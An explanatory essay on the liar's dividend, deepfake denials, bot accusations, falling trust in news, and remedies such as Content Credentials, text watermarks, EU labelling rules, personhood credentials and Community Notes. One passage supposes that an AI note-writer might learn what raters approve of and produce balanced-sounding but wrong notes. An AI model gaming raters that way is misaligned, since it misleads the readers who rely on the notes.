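The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. When a politician calls a damaging video a deepfake, how much a reasonable viewer should concede depends on how common fakes are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures the dividend as the probability that a recording is fake, given only that it has passed a check. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 10% of recordings are fake, one that passes has about a 2% chance of being fake. A viewer who believes that half of all recordings are fake would put the chance at 17%. People who overestimate the number of fakes therefore give liars a larger dividend.

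Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean half of the political footage shown by major broadcasters is fake.

A politician's denial should change a viewer's mind very little. An innocent politician would almost certainly call a fake video fake, but a guilty one has good reason to say the same about a real video. If guilty politicians do this 80% of the time, a denial multiplies the odds that the video is fake by only 1.25, which raises the 2% chance above to about 2.5%.

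In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested how voters react when a politician calls a real scandal fake. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 Americans a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The table compares support for the politician after each version with support when the politician said nothing.

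| Version of the false claim | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed uncertainty | Support rose by 0.17 standard deviations | No significant change in either experiment |
| Blamed opponents | Support rose by 0.21 standard deviations | No significant change in 2021, but a rise of 0.14 in 2022 |

The effects for text are fairly large for a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a response calling the story fake. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

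Video seems to have been harder to deny than text, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the denials were different. A politician responding to a text report only had to say the story was untrue, while one responding to a video had to claim it was a deepfake, which is a more specific and perhaps less plausible accusation. The one significant result for video came just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger and more people had heard of deepfakes.

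It is also unclear how much of this dividend depends on fakes. In one text-only experiment, politicians gained more support by calling a story fake than by apologizing, but not significantly more than by simply denying it. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, but their experiment couldn't test this.

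The claims also did not always work by making people doubt the scandal. The first experiments found no significant effect on belief, possibly because the question was ambiguous. In the last experiment, researchers asked whether the politician had really made the remark. Among participants who saw no response, 44% believed so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a claim that the story was fake.

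A later experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Early in 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026) showed 182 German speakers, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the clip.

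Much of that gap may come from the apology, which confirmed to participants that the politician really had misbehaved. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that doubts about the clip account for only 0.2 of the 1.2 points. The participants were also unlikely to know the politicians, so they had little other information to judge by. Still, participants who saw one of the clips and then read the politician's apology were, on average, still undecided about whether the clip had been manipulated, which suggests that people had become quite ready to doubt video.

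Whether people doubt a video also depends on whom it embarrasses. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. A voter who becomes slightly warier of all videos still learns something from each. Rejecting every embarrassing video of one's own side is worse in this respect, because the voter then learns nothing from those videos.

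### Genuine videos dismissed as AI

In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a black bag out of an upstairs window at the White House. Donald Trump's press team seemed to confirm that it was real, but hours later Trump said it had "got to be fake" because the windows were sealed, according to the Vernon Reporter. He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Farid examined the video and found the shadows physically consistent, Newsday reports. The video was of little importance, but few politicians have described the liar's dividend so openly.

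Knowing about deepfakes can also lead viewers to disbelieve honest people. In March 2026, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He had given a press conference on 12 March, but some users claimed the footage was AI-generated, pointing to what seemed to be a sixth finger on one hand. The fact-checker Tuquero rejected the claim in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*. However, X's chatbot Grok had told users that it could see the extra finger, and it also called later videos of Netanyahu deepfakes, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

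On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself buying coffee and joking about the rumours. IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* reports that some users thought the lighting looked artificial until the café confirmed that he had been there. Another video was unlikely to persuade people who thought AI had made the first one. The café's statement was more useful because it came from people who had no obvious part in making the video.

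A prime minister can visit a café and have journalists verify the video, but few people can do this for every doubted clip. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting" and that not everyone has the means to do it.

Claiming that a recording is an AI fake doesn't always convince people. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that opponents had used AI to make a damaging recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the public's replies and found them mostly distrustful. Many people cited Ardol's reputation in judging his denial, and some told him to stand by what he had said. Their replies don't establish whether the recording was genuine.

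But a denial can be useful even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers war crimes trials in which a commander claims that someone cloned his voice to fake an order. The judges may reject the claim, but only after delays and an expensive dispute between experts. If defendants can easily cause such delays and expense, prosecutors may decide not to use some genuine recordings. Rini's worry that recordings will no longer keep officials honest could then come true in some cases, even if most viewers still believe what they see.

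### Taking people for bots

People can also dismiss a genuine message by deciding that its author isn't real. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) asked Americans what share of social media accounts were bots. The average answer was 32%. Participants next looked at 20 profiles and tried to tell bots from people, without learning whether they were right. Their average estimate then rose to 38%, and they felt less able to recognise bots.

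The first estimate is probably too high. Yan and colleagues compare it with Twitter's figure of 5% for false or spam accounts and an academic estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts were automated in 2017. Participants may have been thinking of bots' share of posts, which can be much higher than their share of accounts. The rise to 38% is hard to interpret because the researchers had no control group that answered twice without seeing the profiles.

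Yan and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people dismiss accounts with opposing political views as bots. Renée DiResta describes the appeal of doing so in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), a 2026 article from the Ukrainian outlet Texty. She says the unsupported claim that strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots was popular because it supported a comforting belief that one's political opponents don't really exist.

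Like bot detectors, even fairly careful users who accuse accounts of being bots will often be wrong when most accounts belong to people. If 10% of the accounts arguing about the flood barrier are bots, and users accuse 30% of the bots and 10% of the people, three-quarters of the accused are people.

A resident accused of being a bot can't easily clear her name, since a bot could also claim to be a real person. If her neighbours believe the accusation, they lose whatever she knows, including her reports of water near the school. They may also underestimate how many people share her view of the barrier. She may decide posting isn't worth the trouble, leaving bots with a larger share of the discussion.

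### Whether trust has fallen too far

Surveys show that trust in the news had already fallen a lot before generative AI arrived. In 1976, 72% of Americans told the pollster Gallup that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. Pew Research Center asks instead whether people have at least some trust in the information they get from particular sources.

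| Americans who trust | 2016 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mass media (Gallup) | 32% | 34% | 28% |
| Information from national news organisations (Pew) | 76% | 61% | 56% |
| Information from social media (Pew) | 34% | 33% | 37% |

Gallup's figure had dropped 38 points before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI-written text can't have caused most of the decline. It has dropped another 6 points since, but it had also dropped 11 points between 2018 and 2022. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey of nearly 50 countries, the share of people who trust most news most of the time stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025.

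Trust in social media has risen slightly. If AI were the main reason for recent falls in trust, we would expect trust in social media to have fallen most, because anyone can post a fake there. AI could still have reduced trust somewhat, with other changes hiding the effect. For example, people may trust social media more because they now follow individual commentators they like.

The experiments don't settle the question either. Schiff, Grohmann, Hoes and their colleagues mostly found that a single warning or false denial had no effect on general trust in the media. Years of hearing that anything could be fake might have a larger effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

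People may also change how they decide what to trust without trusting less overall. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* reports on interviews in 2024 with 45 people in Mexico, the United States and Britain who followed the news online. They relied less than before on how realistic a picture or recording looked, and more on who had published it and the publisher's reputation. The study found no wholesale collapse of trust. It suggests that AI may be ending a period of 150 to 200 years in which recordings had special authority.

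This seems a sensible response and is close to what Harris recommends. But it depends on how well people judge institutions, and many Americans now distrust the news organisations that could confirm a video. The participants also said that checking sources took effort and didn't always work. Like the participants in Yan and colleagues' experiments, they thought other people were easier to fool than themselves.

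Trust seems to have fallen more than reliability for some kinds of speech and less for others. Trust in national news organisations has fallen sharply, but there is no comparable evidence that their reports have become less accurate. Trust in social media has held steady while fake accounts, replies and videos have become much cheaper to make, so readers may now trust unknown accounts too much. It is harder to judge whether people trust video too much or too little, because video from unknown sources has become weaker evidence, but the German experiment suggests that some viewers now doubt genuine clips as well.

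## Which measures make online speech more reliable as evidence?

Companies, governments and platforms have introduced several measures that might make online speech, such as a video of a flood, more reliable as evidence. Adjusting how much people trust the video doesn't do that. Each measure addresses a different weakness, so one can work as intended and still leave a reader badly misled.

| What readers have lost | In the flood example | Measures meant to restore it |
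|---|---|---|
| Known origins | The video could be years old or made with AI | Provenance records, watermarks and labels |
| Honest numbers | One operator could have written all 2,000 replies | Personhood credentials and account verification |
| The cost of posting | Software can post a hundred reports in a minute | Rate limits and fees |
| Accurate content | The street could be dry | Community Notes and AI fact-checking |

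### Signed records of a file's history

A provenance record is tamper-evident data attached to a file that says where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Sony. C2PA describes a process that would work roughly like this for a flood video:

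1. A resident films the high street with a phone that supports the standard. The phone creates a record of when and how the resident made the video.
2. The phone adds a hash to the record. This is a short code computed from the file, and almost any change to the file would produce a different one.
3. The phone signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret one.
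4. If a newsroom trims the video with software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record of the edit.
5. A viewer's app recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If everything matches, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered the protected parts since. This could expose an old flood video that someone posts as tonight's. It could also help people who have a genuine recording but no reputation to back it. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest.

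A valid record doesn't show that a video is truthful. Someone could use a signing camera to film a deepfake playing on a screen. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that people can also enter false information when they add a record to an old file or use a device with weak security. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the standard lets some parts of a file change without invalidating the record, and says that advocates have sometimes overstated what the standard can do. As C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains, trust in a record depends on the signer's identity, so viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

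A missing provenance record is very weak evidence of a fake while few genuine files have one. Suppose a viewer is 50% sure that a video is genuine, and no fakes carry a valid record. If 5% of genuine videos carry one, its absence should lower the viewer's confidence only to 49%. If 95% of genuine videos carried one, its absence should lower it to about 5%. Wide adoption would make the records much more useful, but it would also make people doubt honest witnesses whose old phones don't add them. C2PA says it does not want to create a two-tier system in which people generally trust files less if they lack records.

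Some witnesses have good reason not to want a record of who made their footage. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker gives her name when she installs her editing software, then anonymously sends journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing. If the software adds her details to the file, the record could expose her. C2PA's core standard doesn't require a creator's identity, but extensions can include it.

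### Platforms that lose the records

Provenance records can't help viewers if platforms remove them. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists posted a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials, on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", and they had to open the description to see this.

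In a larger test in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

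Some of these failures began with the AI tools. Meta helps to run C2PA but did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own AI website. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta used another kind of metadata, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything in the test from OpenAI's tools. Labelling can therefore work well when the toolmaker and the platform use the same system.

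These tests used tools from large companies that say they support labelling, so the results don't show how platforms handle content from tools that add no marks. AI Forensics looked instead at AI imagery that other people had posted. About half of the AI posts it found on TikTok had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, where it found only 13. TikTok has since joined C2PA's steering committee and said it would expand its detection of AI content, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

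### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when a platform deletes the metadata. An image watermark can also point to a stored copy of the provenance record.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good options for the next word and normally picks one at random. With a text watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced.

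In a simplified watermark, every choice is between two equally good words, so text without the watermark matches the key about half the time. Suppose a watermarked text contains 100 such choices and someone rewrites half of it. About 75 choices will still match, and fewer than one in a million unwatermarked texts would match that many by luck. A short reply with only eight choices would have about six matches after the same rewriting, but one in seven unwatermarked replies of that length would have at least that many.

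Watermarks are therefore of little use for most of the 2,000 replies under the flood post. They also work poorly on factual text, where often only one next word is correct. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the EU's code on marking AI content discussed a length threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

A watermark in a long text can still mislead readers about the author. Anthropic's detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A resident's accurate report could therefore have a watermark because she used Claude to translate it, while a false rumour typed by hand would have none. Masnick makes a similar objection to labels that show only that someone used AI.

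Most readers can't check for the watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's text detector is available only to certain organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, although anyone can check a file for its provenance record. Keeping the method private makes the watermark harder to remove, but the public then has to rely on others to look for it. Operators can also avoid the watermark by using a model that doesn't add one. As Ferrara points out, marking AI content doesn't authenticate anything else, so courts and newsrooms still need reliable records of where genuine evidence came from.

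### Labelling laws

The European Union now requires many companies to mark and label AI content. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and for people and organisations that use them professionally:

- Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
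- Providers must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video.
- Professional users must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed its substance or has editorial control over it. Checking the spelling doesn't count as review.

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the duty to mark AI output from 2 August to 2 December, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm COBALT reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The Commission says the delay covers only systems already on the market before 2 August. The delay has now ended, so those older systems must mark their output too. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide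 turnover.

The law doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A resident who makes a fake flood video as a prank therefore doesn't have to label it under Article 50, although the company behind the tool must mark it. People running a covert campaign may have to label their deepfakes but are unlikely to comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting the marking and labelling duties. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, according to Anthropic. The code calls for marks that can survive a screenshot and encourages platforms to keep metadata. Slaughter and May notes that it may be hard to decide who is liable when someone removes a mark and spreads the fake. The law will probably make honest companies' AI content easier to identify, but it will do less to expose deliberate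 deception, and it doesn't address whether the content is true.

### One person, one account

None of this shows how many people are behind 2,000 replies, because one operator could type them all by hand. Personhood credentials address this problem by providing digital proof that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, without revealing who. *Personhood credentials* (2024) argues that they are needed because advanced AI can get past CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots) and strict identity checks give away too much private information.

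It may seem impossible to limit people to one account each without knowing who they are. One common design does it by separating the organisation that checks the person from the website that uses the result:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it in scrambled form, without seeing the number itself.
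3. When the person joins the town's forum, the phone proves that it holds a signed number without revealing the number or the person's name.
4. The phone also combines the secret number with the forum's name to produce a code. The same person always gets the same code on that forum, so the forum can refuse a second account.

The code is different on every website, so two websites can't use it to match up their users. The issuer knows who has a credential but not where they use it. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, someone might be able to open three accounts, but not a thousand.

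Credentials would help readers who don't know what share of the flood reports are fabricated, because they could count only the accounts that have them. The forum wouldn't have to ban accounts without them, since it could show both totals.

Many people may be unable to get a credential. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others lack a suitable phone. If these people hold different views from everyone else, counting only accounts with credentials would distort the picture of public opinion. Issuers can use something other than official documents. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises, but regulators in several countries have objected to how it handles this data.

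Surveillance is a second concern. The cryptography can hide a person's name from the forum, but it can't stop a government from requiring credentials on every website or refusing them to its critics. A badly designed system could also let the issuer and the forum combine their records. People with the most to fear from being identified might stop posting, even if the system never exposed anyone.

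People can also rent out their credentials. At $20 each, a thousand accounts would cost an operator $20,000, which a well-funded campaign could afford. But the forum can permanently block the code of any account it catches, so the operator would have to find a new person each time. Credentials make fake crowds more expensive and limit their size, but don't prevent them.

A credential shows that a person controls the account, but not that they wrote the message, believe it or have seen what it describes. Even an honest credential holder can post AI-written text or copy a neighbour's message.

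Ordinary account verification can be much weaker. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the blue tick that had previously marked accounts it had checked, so the tick now showed little more than that someone had paid. Someone bought one for an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free, which the company had to deny. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the design of the blue tick deceptive.

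### Limits and fees

AI has reduced the effort of writing, and rate limits and fees are meant to partly offset that. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and its moderators were seeing more papers that were thin and narrow in scope.

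Submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, which *Times Higher Education* reported was then a record. Doubling in two years means growing by about 3% a month, so October's 4.4% rise gives no sign that the cap slowed growth. Submissions might have risen even more without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed. A cap on each person also doesn't limit how many people submit, so if AI lets 10,000 more researchers write one paper each, none of them will reach the limit.

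A limit can still spread moderators' attention more evenly. But it doesn't restore the effort that once went into each paper, and it holds back a productive honest researcher as much as someone who posts AI-written filler. On social media, limits also work only if people can't easily open more accounts. A rule of one comment per name would not have stopped the student who sent US regulators 7.7 million comments under invented names.

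Fees make it more expensive to run many accounts or send many messages. In October 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post. At that price, a thousand fake accounts cost $1,000 a year, which might deter a spammer who earns a few cents from each account but not a government trying to influence an election. Readers can't tell how much an author cares from a fee that everyone can afford, as they can from a carefully written letter. A higher fee might be better evidence of that, but it would also silence some people who have useful information but little money.

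### Notes that opponents agree on

Other measures deal with the content itself. On X, volunteers can write Community Notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. The system shows notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another. If it simply showed the notes with the most votes, a large group could approve any note that suited its side.

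X has published the method. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The system estimates raters' viewpoints, along with the other numbers, from past ratings alone, by finding the values that fit those ratings best. If people rate a note as helpful only because it suits their side, the last term accounts for their approval and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X has generally required a score of at least 0.40 before showing a note.

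Suppose two people write notes on a post about the flood barrier. The average rating for all notes is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and supporters of the barrier have a viewpoint of +1 while opponents have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | Overall approval | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 83% | 0.2 |
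| Second note | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 |

X would show only the second note, although the first has slightly more approval overall. Agreement between usual opponents is better evidence than the same amount of agreement among allies, because loyalty to one side can't explain it. Both sides can still share a mistake, so their agreement isn't proof. An operator could also make fake accounts act like opponents and then agree on a note, so the method still depends on genuine ratings.

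Community notes reduce sharing once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44%. But over a post's whole lifetime, reposts fell by only about 12%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared. An earlier study of community notes by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that introducing them had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes came too late.

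Many notes never appear, because too few people rate them or the two sides disagree. Delay and disagreement matter most in the first half hour of a flood, when drivers need corrections immediately.

AI can write Community Notes faster. In 2025 X began to let AI systems propose notes, while people continued to rate them. In one study, researchers used a language model to combine several existing notes into one, and participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. But notes still have to wait for enough human ratings. An AI system that learns what raters approve of might also produce notes that sound balanced but are wrong, particularly on subjects where raters can't check the facts.

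### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Readers can ask a chatbot to check a claim instead of waiting for a fact-checking note. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), showing people political headlines with ChatGPT's verdict on each. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. It was often unsure about true headlines and sometimes called them false, which made people less likely to believe the mislabeled ones. People also became more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

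That version of ChatGPT is very old, and current models can search for recent reports, so they should do better on most claims. They can still fail on breaking news, as Grok did in March 2026 when it misidentified real footage of Benjamin Netanyahu as fake. When many people consult the same chatbot, they may all make the same mistake.

Chatbots have had more success at changing beliefs that people already hold. In a 2024 experiment in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false.

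This is strong evidence that accurate, specific answers can persuade people whom many had thought impossible to persuade. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and committed believers may be less willing to start one outside a study. A similar system was also about as good at promoting conspiracy theories in the later experiments, so users need some way to know whether somebody has made the AI stick to the truth.

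### What missing labels suggest

Labelling some false posts can make unlabelled ones seem more credible, which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called the implied truth effect. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable than when there were no warnings.

Some of this extra trust can be reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are false and fact-checkers label ten of them. Ten of the remaining 90 are false, so readers should be 89% confident in an unlabelled post, up from 80%. Readers go wrong if they assume that fact-checkers have examined everything and treat unlabelled posts as almost certainly true. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post. If they labelled two of the 20 false posts, confidence in the rest should rise only to 82%.

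AI labels could have the same side effect. If 20 of 100 images on Instagram were AI-generated and the platform labelled them at the rate Indicator found, about three would have labels. An unlabelled image would still have an 18% chance of being AI-generated, but a viewer who thought Instagram labelled all AI images would take it for a real photograph.

Harris argues that removing misinformation can have this effect too, because users who know that a platform removes false posts may trust the ones it misses. He adds that this concern is weaker for posts that many people have seen. Moderators are more likely to have caught a fake that has circulated widely for some time than a new one from a small account, so if a widely seen post is still up, that is some evidence that it is real.

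Platforms could reduce the problem by showing which posts somebody has checked. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because participants no longer took a missing warning to mean a headline had passed a check.

### Relying on accountable sources

Readers can avoid many of these difficulties by relying on sources that have something to lose if they are wrong, such as established news organisations. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) argues that technical measures also depend on such institutions. A certificate of authenticity is of no use to someone who distrusts its issuer. Wihbey also thinks that many people no longer care whether content is authentic, but this seems less well established. People who share an obviously fake video for fun may still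 want accurate information about, for example, a flood in their area.

Wihbey notes that journalism, universities and libraries are under financial and political pressure, and wants platforms to help pay for local news and give priority to verified sources.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that relying on established sources could also push ordinary people out of public debate. If AI-written posts flood people's feeds, readers and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Attention would then go to celebrities, politicians and large brands. Schroeder and colleagues accept that relying more on accountable news outlets could make information more reliable, and say the outcome depends partly on how open and varied those outlets are.

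Established sources also miss a great deal. Suppose a national broadcaster reports 10% of the floods in small towns and wrongly reports a flood on 0.1% of dry evenings. Its reports have a likelihood ratio of 100, so a reader who is 5% confident that the river has flooded should be 84% confident after seeing a report. If the broadcaster reports nothing, the reader's confidence should fall only to about 4.5%. Someone who waits for the broadcaster will seldom believe in a flood that didn't happen, but will miss nine out of ten real floods.

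People can be accountable online without being famous or using their real names. If an account has reported floods for five years and its reports have usually matched the river gauge, its next report is good evidence, and its owner would lose a useful reputation by lying. Platforms could make such records easier to check, for example by showing how often an account's earlier claims were corrected. New users would still start without a record, and someone could build a reliable record in order to deceive people later, but that would take years of accurate reporting.
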